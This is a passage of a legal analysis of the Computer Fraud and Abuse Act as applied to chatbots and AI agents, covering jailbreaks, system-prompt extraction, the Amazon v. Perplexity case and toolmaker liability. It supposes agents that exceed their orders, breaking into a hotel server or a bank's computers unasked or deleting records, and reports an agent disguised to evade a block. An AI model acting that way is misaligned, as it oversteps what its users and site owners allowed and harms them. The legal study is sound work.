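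Before *Van Buren*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* about users who trick an image classifier into a wrong answer. They found that the user had passed no technical gate and had caused no "damage", since the system and its data still worked. They were less sure about users who copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, which researchers had done to commercial services for under $3. On the broad reading of the Act, this might have been a crime if the terms banned it. *Van Buren* rejected that reading, so a person who copies a model this way should now face a contract or trade secret claim. Someone who breaks into the provider's server and takes the model's files would still violate the Act.

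The table assumes that the user acts deliberately and knows the facts that make the access forbidden.

| What the user does | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|
| Asks for banned content from his own account | Broken contract only |
| Jailbreaks the chatbot from his own account | Almost certainly a broken contract only |
| Uses a stolen password or access key | Crime: access without authorization |
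| Comes back after the provider has clearly barred him | Probably a crime |
| Gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's private records | Crime: obtaining information from an area closed to him |
| Sends traffic meant to make the service fail | Crime if it causes damage, even from his own account |

The CFAA applies most clearly when someone uses a stolen access key. In late 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using customers' stolen keys to make its AI image service produce content the service was designed to block. Requesting that content would have breached Microsoft's terms whoever did it, but the use of stolen keys brought the case under the CFAA.

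It is harder to say whether someone commits a crime by returning to a service that has closed his account. An automated message that an account has broken the rules may not tell its owner that he can never open another, but a letter telling him to stay off the service altogether leaves little doubt. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit gave great weight to such a letter. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that it would be bizarre if a letter, which nobody has agreed to, had more legal force than a contract. The best defence of giving the letter more weight is that it tells one person to keep out, while terms of service set conditions for everybody and most people never read them.

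Accessing other people's data is a crime because of what the user reaches, whatever method he uses. A message can trick a chatbot with access to a company's customer records into fetching the wrong ones. Someone who writes such a message on purpose has done something similar to Morris, who sent the finger service text that made a machine run his instructions. Nobody had given Morris that access, and it would not have mattered if he had written the text in plain English. But a customer who asks about his own order and receives a stranger's address has not intentionally accessed the stranger's data.

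A chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its provider gives it, falls between these cases. The provider may regard the prompt as a closed area, while a user may argue that the chatbot revealed it in a conversation the user was allowed to have. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor under the CFAA over attempts to extract its system prompt. The user's argument seems stronger where the provider only instructed the chatbot not to repeat the prompt and did not protect it with a separate account or lock, though footnote 8 still gives the provider an argument.

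### Do people who test AI systems still need to worry?

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) reports a popular view among researchers that the remaining legal risk is civil, and attributes it to *Van Buren*, the 2022 policy and similar changes in copyright law. For someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account, this view is largely right, at least about the CFAA. She needs no special protection for research because she has not entered any part of the system that was closed to her.

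The worry is better founded for tests that reach closed areas, such as checking whether a chatbot leaks customer records. These testers depend on the good-faith exception, which was written for research on security flaws. The research platform HackerOne asked the Justice Department to explain how the exception applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a study of whether a model gives racist advice may find no security flaw. Such a study rarely needs unauthorized access, which limits the risk of prosecution, but a tester who strays into private data while looking for bias could not be sure that the exception applied.

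In January 2026 HackerOne offered companies a standard pledge to adopt, promising not to sue good-faith AI researchers and to support them if someone else does. The pledge covers the civil risk, which the Department's policy does not address, but only at companies that adopt it. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks testers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability and not to take or delete data. Following those limits also strengthens a tester's case for good faith if a prosecutor examines her work.

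Xiao and colleagues think the popular view overlooks fraud. They had planned to test commercial age-verification systems by having participants wear simple disguises and show various identity cards. With a legal clinic, they worked out how to avoid unauthorized access, but then found that the deception itself could break the law. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications, and other laws cover false or borrowed identity documents. Telling a chatbot that one is a nurse to get a franker answer is far from fraud, because it is hard to say what property the provider has lost. Holding somebody else's passport up to an age check is much riskier, even if the page is open to everyone.

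## When a program acts for a user, who has accessed the computer?

Most disputes under the CFAA have been about permission, because it was usually obvious who had used the computer. It is less obvious with AI agents, which operate computers with little step-by-step direction. For example, when a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes, a model on the developer's servers may pick each click while a browser on the customer's laptop sends the requests to the shop. If the shop has told the developer to stay away, a court has to decide who used the shop's computers before it can decide whether that person or company had permission.

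### What counts as access

The statute punishes a person who "accesses" a computer but does not define the word. In the 2003 article that anticipated the charges against Lori Drew, Orin Kerr proposed that any successful interaction with a computer should count as access. Under this definition, someone who sends a command that the computer carries out has accessed it, even if the command only loads a web page. The limits of the crime then depend almost entirely on authorization. Patricia Bellia, a law professor at Notre Dame, reads the word more narrowly, so that a person accesses a computer only by getting past a barrier that keeps others out, such as a password check.

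The two readings differ when someone reaches a computer but does not get into it. Anthony Allen had his computer dial numbers until it found a telephone company's machines, but prosecutors could not show that he had ever got past the password prompt. The Kansas Supreme Court held in 1996, under a state law, that he had not accessed the machines. On Kerr's reading he had, because they answered his call.

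In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of it. That sounds closer to Bellia's reading than Kerr's, although it is not clear what "entering" means for a website open to everyone. Kerr looks for a command, and Bellia looks for someone who passes a barrier. Neither reading is enough for AI agents, because when a program sends the command and passes the barrier, a court still has to decide whose act that was.

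### How Perplexity's assistant shops

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). It is the first federal appeals court ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's commentary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's browser, never with Perplexity's servers, though the screenshots may show pages from the customer's private account. The judges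 thought EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity, explained this most clearly.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Browsers normally send websites a short line of text that identifies them, called the user-agent string. Perplexity did not use a string that would reveal the Assistant, so Amazon could not easily identify and block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that the disguise interfered with its security and that Comet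 made shopping worse for customers, for example by not letting them add products to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November.

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, thought the case was close but granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. It barred Perplexity's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). Chesney reasoned that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's staff had also spent many hours detecting and blocking the agent, and the cost of that time easily met the $5,000 loss a civil suit requires. The order never took practical effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

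### "A tool, not a person"

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. That analogy would have helped Amazon. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August 2026 the three judges overturned the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, began with the statute's word "whoever", which means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not have accessed anything. He then held that, on the evidence so far, Perplexity had not used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. The users had entered them with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received the users' screenshots and sent back instructions, but that did not by itself amount to entry.

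The case depended on whether Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. Calling the Assistant a tool does not clear Perplexity, because a company is a person under the Act and a person is responsible for what they do with a tool. The opinion stresses that Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, but it never explains why choosing each click from a distance is different from making it.

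The judges found support in the rule of lenity. They wrote that Amazon's reading would be novel and far from the Act's purpose of preventing hacking, and that it might make criminals of ordinary shoppers, since anyone who asked Perplexity to shop would be helping it to break in. That fear is somewhat overstated, because helping is a crime only if the helper intends the crime to succeed, and few shoppers know what Amazon has told Perplexity. But under the judges' own answer, the user is the one who accesses Amazon, and so is also the first person to blame if that access is unauthorized.

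The ruling is narrow. The judges interpreted "access" before any trial, on an incomplete record, and did not consider whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be accessing the computer. They left open claims in tort and Amazon's right to regulate its customers through its terms of service. They applied the same reasoning to California's computer crime law, although its definition of access may be wider. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's.

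Most specialists reacted favorably. EFF called the result legally and technically right. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also welcomed it but warned that Perplexity might not be "out of the woods just yet".

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals judges something its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reads the new complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon's allegation could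 still revive the CFAA claim if it concerns how the Assistant works, because the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them. The trial court appears not to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

### Earlier software that acted for its users

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered users' contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, it caused messages to be sent to their friends within Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA because users could not give it permission that Facebook had withdrawn. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), written before the reversal, noted that no court had previously applied this rule to AI agents.

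The facts closely resemble Amazon's. In both cases a customer let a company's software act in an account, and the website told the company to keep out. The judges in 2026 distinguished the earlier case mainly because the court there had assumed, without discussion, that Power was the one accessing Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* offers a more substantial difference, which is that Power's own systems sent the messages, whereas Perplexity's traffic to Amazon passes through the customer's computer. That contrast is probably the best way to reconcile the two rulings, though the 2026 opinion does not draw it.

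In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court sided with BrandTotal, whose browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to people using the site normally. The judge held that collecting data from a user's computer was not access to Meta's computers, and also relied on the rule of lenity. Perplexity cited this case, but the Ninth Circuit found it an imperfect match because the Assistant moves around Amazon's site instead of passively recording pages.

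Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, offers a third comparison, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which ticket brokers used RMG's software to grab scarce tickets as soon as they went on sale. Goldman calls the facts murky, but understands that the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that the cases could be consistent if a software company becomes the legally relevant actor once it does enough to help its customers. He worries that nobody knows how much help is enough, so companies will pay heavily to find out in court.

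### Whose orders did the program follow?

This question was easier to answer in *Morris*. The worm was as much a tool as Perplexity's Assistant is, and nobody doubted that Morris had accessed the machines it entered, because he launched it with instructions to enter them. Perplexity also wrote its program, but the customer decides to send it to Amazon.

*Morris* also shows that the route of the traffic cannot always determine who accessed a computer. Morris's worm copied itself from one infected machine to the next, so most of the break-ins came from earlier victims' computers. If access required a connection from the defendant's own computer, Morris would have accessed only the first few machines.

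The person who starts a program is not always the one who accesses the computer. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles announced a case in May 2025 against Ryan Kramer, who had posted software online that claimed to generate AI art but contained a hidden file giving him access to the computers of people who installed it. One of them was a Disney employee, and Kramer used what he found to get into the company's internal messages. He agreed to plead guilty to a CFAA offence. The employee had started the program, but it did what Kramer intended, so Kramer was the one who broke into the computer.

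| Case | Who gave the order | Where the requests came from | Whom the court held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morris* | Morris | At first a machine at MIT, then infected computers | Morris |
| *Power Ventures* | Power, after users agreed | Power's systems, on Cooley's account | Power |
| *BrandTotal* | Nobody; the extension recorded what users opened | Users' browsers | Not BrandTotal, for the extension's passive recording |
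| *RMG* | Ticket brokers | Addresses linked to RMG, on Goldman's account | RMG, on several theories |
| *Perplexity* | Customers | Customers' browsers | Not Perplexity, on the facts so far |

The order explains most of these results, and the route the rest. *Power Ventures* and *RMG* are the hard cases because users had agreed to or asked for what the software did.

### How much control makes the developer the intruder?

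A developer would clearly be accessing a website if it sent its agent there for its own purposes, for instance to collect prices while the customer slept. The developer would then be using the customer's open browser only as a way to reach the site, much as the worm used infected machines to reach others.

The harder case is an agent that does exactly what the customer asks but runs on the developer's servers. It logs in from there with the customer's password and exchanges data directly with the website's computers. Cooley warns that such agents carry more legal risk than ones that work through the user's computer, and *Power Ventures* supports the warning. But it seems strange that the same order and clicks might be lawful if the browser runs on a laptop and unlawful if it runs in a data center. Goldman points to a copyright case in which Cablevision, a television company, recorded programs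 for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, a customer who orders an agent to shop is the one shopping, wherever the agent runs.

Cablevision's recorder carried out a specific command, however, while an AI agent given a vague order has to choose the steps itself. The comparison becomes weaker as the developer's model decides more. A customer who names the shop and the product has made the important choice, but one who says "get me the best deal you can" leaves the choice of websites to the model. The owner of a website that has expressly barred the agent could then argue more convincingly that the developer sent it there.

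Amazon's strongest fact is probably the alleged update, because no customer asked Perplexity to disguise the Assistant. If the allegation is true, Perplexity alone decided to bypass a barrier aimed at its product. But disguising the agent does not itself access Amazon's computers, and someone still has to send the agent there. The evasion might instead show that Perplexity knowingly helped customers get in by a method Amazon had blocked. That help would be a crime only if the customers' own access was a crime.

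Amazon's customers have accounts, and a rule against using agents limits how they may use them, much as MySpace limited what its members could put on a profile. After *Van Buren*, breaking such a rule is very unlikely to be a federal crime. Amazon has since started warning users more directly. When it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, a pop-up warned that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions its customers had accepted. According to Constantin, Meta had refused a request to take Amazon out of Muse. Because the warning excludes the agent and not the customer, it is weaker than a letter telling a particular person to stay off the site. A customer who deliberately gets around the block has a weaker defense, because he knows he is defeating a technical barrier.

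### The person who orders a break-in

Suppose a man who has lost his job tells an AI agent to get into his old firm's payroll server and retrieve the salary data. The agent gets in through an unpatched flaw and copies the data. The man is the principal, and he does not need to know which flaw the agent used, just as Morris did not know which password would open a given machine. The offence of obtaining information requires that he intended access without authorization, and his order shows that he did.

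The law reached the same result long before computers. A man who gives a child a key and sends her to take a neighbor's silver is the thief, because she is innocent and acts for him. Section 2(b) of Title 18, part of the general statute on principals, punishes anyone who willfully causes another to do what would be a crime if he did it himself. Prosecutors hardly need that provision for software, because in *Sullivan*, where an employee's dormant code disabled handheld computers, the court had already treated a program's later acts as its author's own.

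Some other charges do not apply because the agent is not a person. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so a user who works only with agents has not conspired, however many he uses. He also cannot aid and abet an agent, because a program does not commit crimes. He can be guilty of an attempt if the agent tries and fails. If the agent refuses, an attempt is harder to prove, because it requires a substantial step towards the crime and not just a wish to commit it. A request that included a password he had stolen would be easier to prosecute than a vague question.

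### An agent that does more than its user asked

When an agent exceeds its orders, the user's liability for the break-in is a separate question from his liability for the damage. If the agent crashes the payroll server while copying the file, the man never wanted the crash, but he intended the break-in, so he is in the same position as the student whose copying program crashed the library's server. He is guilty of reckless damage if he knew the agent might well crash the server, and of the misdemeanor in (a)(5)(C) if he did not foresee the crash.

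The agent might instead go on from the payroll server to the computers of the firm's bank, which its user never mentioned. The user has intentionally accessed the bank's computers only if his order covered them. An order to get in anywhere useful would cover them, as Morris's instructions to his worm covered thousands of strangers' machines, but an order confined to one server would not. Even under the narrower order, he may be liable if the agent damages the bank's machines, because (a)(5) punishes damage that results from the unauthorized access, and its text does not limit this to damage to the computer he meant to enter. His best defence would be that nobody could have foreseen the agent's move to the bank, so the entry he ordered did not legally cause the damage.

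A user who asks for something lawful is in a much better position. Suppose a traveler tells an agent to find a cheap hotel room, and the agent, without asking, breaks into a hotel's server to read unpublished rates. The traveler has not committed the offense of obtaining information, because it requires intentional access. Carelessness or recklessness in choosing or supervising the agent does not meet that requirement. The misdemeanor for unforeseen damage does not apply either, because it also requires an intentional break-in.

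That protection ends when he learns what is happening. If the agent reports that it has found a way past the hotel's login and he tells it to continue, he has ordered the rest of the intrusion. Courts also treat a person as knowing a fact if he strongly suspects it and deliberately avoids confirming it. A traveler who switches off the agent's reports because he suspects it is breaking in to get prices would run a real risk of liability, although it is less clear that this doctrine can establish intent as well as knowledge.

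A user may also run an agent on a computer he has permission to use. For example, an office worker might tell an agent to tidy a customer database, and the agent might delete all the records. The loss may be large, and he might lose his job or face a civil claim. But like the librarian who carelessly crashes the catalogue at work, he has committed no crime under the CFAA.

### Executive Order 14409 and prosecutions involving AI

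President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), also focuses on users. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize three statutes, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and any other applicable federal criminal law, against people who use AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" or to further another crime during such access. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully when the data is later used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

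The word "illegally" limits the priority to access that was already a crime, so the order doesn't settle whether a shopper using Comet has broken the law. The mention of wire fraud may matter more in practice. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year for the basic offence of obtaining information, so a prosecutor who can show a scheme to take money or property has a much more serious charge available. The same order sets up a voluntary arrangement for government testing of developers' most capable models, which may not be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

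AI was only the bait in Kramer's case, but another federal case involves the alleged use of a real AI tool. In December 2025, prosecutors announced charges against Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers whom a government contractor had fired that February. According to the indictment, Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases holding government information. Prosecutors allege that a minute after deleting one that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

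The alleged crime is the deletion, and it would be the same crime if he had looked up the answer in a manual. The question matters as evidence, because a person who wants to erase the logs probably knows that he has done something wrong. When someone sends an AI agent to break into a computer, prosecutors may often have even better evidence if the order survives, because a person directing an agent usually has to write down what he wants, whereas investigators had to infer Morris's intentions from his code.

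## When is a toolmaker guilty of a customer's crime?

Morris released his own worm, and the people behind the false MySpace profile used it themselves, so neither court had to consider a toolmaker, someone who writes, sells or publishes software that another person then uses to commit a crime. Apart from password trafficking, the CFAA has no offence aimed at toolmakers. Prosecutors rely on the general federal law of aiding and abetting and conspiracy, which judges developed in cases about counterfeit money, illegal whiskey, morphine and guns.

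### Helping with someone else's crime

To convict a helper under section 2 of Title 18, prosecutors must prove that somebody else committed the crime, that the defendant did something to help, and that he intended the crime to succeed.

Prosecutors do not have to convict the customer to convict the toolmaker of aiding the crime. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for helping a tax official accept illegal gifts, although a jury had acquitted the official of some of the same charges. A toolmaker can therefore be guilty even if the customer is abroad and out of reach, as long as prosecutors can prove what the customer did.

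A small act of help can make someone guilty of aiding a crime, but only if he knew about the crime in advance. Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana sale in Utah at which the buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs. One of the two men in the sellers' car then fired at the buyer. Prosecutors could not be sure which man it was, so they argued that Rosemond was guilty of using a gun in a drug deal even if the other man was the shooter. In 2014 the Supreme Court accepted that helping with the drug sale was enough of an act, even if he did nothing to help with the gun. But by seven votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Rosemond v. United States*, it required proof that he knew about the gun while he still had a realistic chance to walk away. A toolmaker who hears of a break-in only afterwards has therefore not aided that one, though he may aid the next if he goes on helping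 the same customer.

Courts still judge a helper's intent by a standard that Judge Learned Hand wrote in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni had sold counterfeit bills to a man who resold them, and prosecutors charged Peoni with aiding the second buyer's possession. Hand held that a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni had been paid and did not care what happened to the bills next, so he was not the second buyer's accomplice.

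In Rosemond's case, the Court said that a helper's intent must cover the whole crime, but it left open whether he is also guilty of a further crime that naturally resulted from the one he meant to help. If a toolmaker deliberately helps a customer break into a server and the server crashes, the customer is guilty of the misdemeanor in (a)(5)(C) even if he did not foresee the crash. Prosecutors could argue that the toolmaker is guilty too, because he intended everything the customer had to intend, but the Supreme Court has not decided the point.

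### Sugar and morphine

A conspiracy needs only an agreement, but a conspirator is usually liable for every foreseeable crime his partners commit to further the plan. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a man's convictions for tax frauds his brother committed, even though he himself was in prison for part of the time. So a toolmaker who joins one customer's scheme may be liable for a long series of break-ins.

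Every sale involves an agreement, so courts must decide when an agreement to sell goods becomes an agreement to commit the buyer's crime. The Supreme Court considered this twice within three years. *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned dealers near Utica, New York, whose sugar, yeast and cans ended up at illegal stills. A jury convicted five suppliers of conspiring with the distillers, according to PastPaperHero's study guide *United States v. Falcone, 311 U.S. 205 (1940)*. Hand's court overturned the convictions, and the Supreme Court agreed on the narrow ground that the evidence didn't show the suppliers knew of a conspiracy among the distillers. It might have shown that they knew somebody was distilling illegally, but nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing that it exists.

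Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company, sold morphine to a small-town doctor named John Tate, who was supplying addicts. The average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which amounted to at least 300 times as much morphine a year. The company gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. Justice Rutledge wrote that the evidence supported an inference that the company knew of Tate's illegal sales and intended to cooperate with him.

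Rutledge also distinguished between sugar and morphine. Anyone may buy sugar for ordinary reasons, but the law restricted morphine because of the harm it can do, so a seller can infer much more about the buyer from a huge order for morphine. A password manager is like sugar, and a program that encrypts a stranger's files and displays a ransom demand is closer to morphine. Many security tools fall between the two, since a company's own testers and the criminals attacking it may use the same scanner. The nature of the product affects how readily a jury may infer what the seller knew and wanted, but it does not settle the seller's guilt.

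### Looking away on purpose

A seller cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge of a customer's crime. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A person who merely takes a known risk, or who should have noticed one, does not meet this test.

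*Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Court took its willful blindness test from criminal law. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that the Court was settling a question for criminal defendants without hearing from defense lawyers. Criminal courts now use the test. A software maker that never monitors its customers because monitoring is expensive has not taken steps to avoid learning a particular fact. A manager who reads three detailed complaints about one customer and then tells staff to delete any more without opening them has probably taken such steps. Willful blindness only replaces knowledge, so prosecutors must still prove that the manager intended the crime to succeed.

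### Suppliers who know that some customers are criminals

Any maker of popular software knows that some of its customers are criminals. The Supreme Court has recently considered three cases against suppliers in that position, all of them civil suits for money.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. A federal statute allows such suits against anyone who aids a terrorist attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew the group recruited and raised money on their sites, that their algorithms recommended its videos, and that they removed too little of its material.

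All nine justices sided with the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that the companies had treated the group like their billions of other users, and that their algorithms matched any content with anyone likely to watch it. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used the sites. The rest of the complaint was that the companies failed to stop the group, and failing to act is rarely aiding unless the law imposes a separate duty to act. Thomas, citing *Direct Sales*, wrote that a supplier might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold "such dangerous wares" that selling them to a terrorist group amounted to helping with an attack.

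Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products, with an exception for a maker that knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico argued that the makers had aided dealers who sold illegally to traffickers working for drug cartels. The justices again ruled unanimously for the suppliers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified any illegal sale that a maker had helped with, and that the makers sold only to independent distributors, which then supplied the dealers. Mexico also said that cartels coveted guns with names such as "El Jefe", but Kagan answered that these may also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

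The third case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices that someone had used particular connections to pirate music. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy in that period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose, and that a copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

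Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought this rule too narrow. They would have allowed a claim based on ordinary aiding and abetting, but it would still have failed because the notices identified only an internet connection. The person using it could have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

Of these rulings, *Smith & Wesson* matters most to criminal defendants, because Mexico's claim depended on section 2, which required the Court to interpret the criminal law of aiding and abetting. Mexico lost even though it needed only to make plausible allegations, so a prosecutor who could show no more than Mexico alleged could hardly prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

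*Taamneh* interpreted a different statute. The Court drew heavily on criminal law but noted that the civil and criminal rules might not be identical, and Justice Jackson warned in a concurrence that the decision's general principles might not carry over to other contexts. Defendants will certainly try to use it anyway. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, suggests that the decision's requirement of "culpable participation" could support an argument that routine newsgathering is not criminal aiding and abetting.

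*Cox* is the least useful ruling for a criminal defendant. The majority was reluctant to expand a kind of copyright liability that judges had created, whereas Congress wrote section 2. A toolmaker charged under section 2 therefore cannot insist that prosecutors prove inducement or a tailored product, but he can still cite *Cox* for the principle that knowing about a customer's wrongdoing is different from intending it.

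### One customer in a thousand

Suppose a company sells a program that lets technicians control computers remotely. Each of its million customers pays $50 a year, and the company knows from police reports that one in a thousand uses the program to break into other people's computers. These 1,000 customers provide $50,000 of its $50 million in annual revenue, but the company does not know who they are.

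The company is not an accomplice to its customers' crimes. It knows what proportion of them are criminals, but it doesn't know of any particular crime it would be helping with, and it treats the criminals like everyone else. It is not willfully blind either. Suppose it has a million customers, 1,000 of them criminals, and could buy a screening system that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. The system would flag 900 criminals and 9,990 honest people, so only about one flagged customer in twelve would be a criminal. Even if the company ignored the flags, it would have no reason to believe that any particular flagged customer was probably a criminal.

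Now suppose that a customer writes to the company under his own name, says that on Friday he will use the program to break into his former employer's payroll server, and asks to renew his subscription. A manager reads the message, decides that it is none of the company's business, and renews at the usual price. The customer breaks in on Friday. The manager knew who would commit the crime and when, early enough to refuse, and the renewal was an act that helped the customer, so only the manager's intent is in doubt.

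Judges have disagreed about this situation since 1940. Under Hand's view, the manager is not guilty, because he did not care whether the break-in succeeded. In *Backun v. United States*, decided that year, Judge John Parker of the Fourth Circuit took the opposite view, reasoning that someone who sells a gun to a buyer he knows is planning a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he had charged the full price. In *Cox*, Sotomayor used a similar example to argue that a person who acts while certain of a result can be treated as intending it. But the whole Court had said in *Smith & Wesson* that it was "far from clear" that supplying known lawbreakers on ordinary terms could ever be enough, and in *Rosemond* it had expressly declined to decide whether a gun-store owner is guilty if he knows what his customer will do and does not care.

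The manager therefore faces a real risk of conviction. A jury may infer intent from knowledge this specific, and few jurors would sympathize with him. His position would be better if the subscription had months left and he had let it continue, because failing to cancel is an omission.

Finally, suppose the customer also asks for a mode that hides the program from whoever is using the computer it controls, and explains why he needs it. The manager has a programmer build it. The mode has innocent uses, such as installing updates without interrupting anyone, but the manager ordered it for this break-in. As in *Direct Sales*, the seller has gone out of its way to make one buyer's crime easier, and a jury could easily find that the manager wanted the crime to succeed. If the police arrest the customer before the break-in, nobody has aided a completed one, but the manager and the customer may already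 be guilty of conspiracy.

### How a company comes to have a guilty mind

A company can act and think only through people, so federal law holds it guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The employee need not be senior, and a company policy against the conduct is not a complete defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld an antitrust conviction even though the hotel's purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions when he threatened a supplier. The manager who ordered the hidden mode could therefore make his employer guilty as well as himself.

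Convicting a company is harder when no single employee both did the act and had the guilty mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, and the bank did not report it. The First Circuit allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew, so that the bank could not avoid guilt by dividing up the work. Other courts have been wary of this method, and in 2010 the District of Columbia Circuit rejected it as a way to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

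In the example, a support clerk might read the customer's message while a billing system renews the subscription automatically. Combining what the employees knew might show that the company knew of the plan, but it would not show that anyone there wanted the break-in to succeed. The company is therefore probably not guilty of aiding it.

### Offences aimed at the tool

Congress has avoided some of these difficulties by making it a crime to supply certain tools. Prosecutors using these laws do not have to prove that any customer committed a crime.

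| Law | What it forbids | Mental state | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, paragraph (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords or similar information that allows unauthorized access | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | 1 year |
| 18 U.S.C. § 2512 | Making, possessing, selling or advertising devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications | Intent as to the act; knowing, or having reason to know, what the design is for | 5 years |
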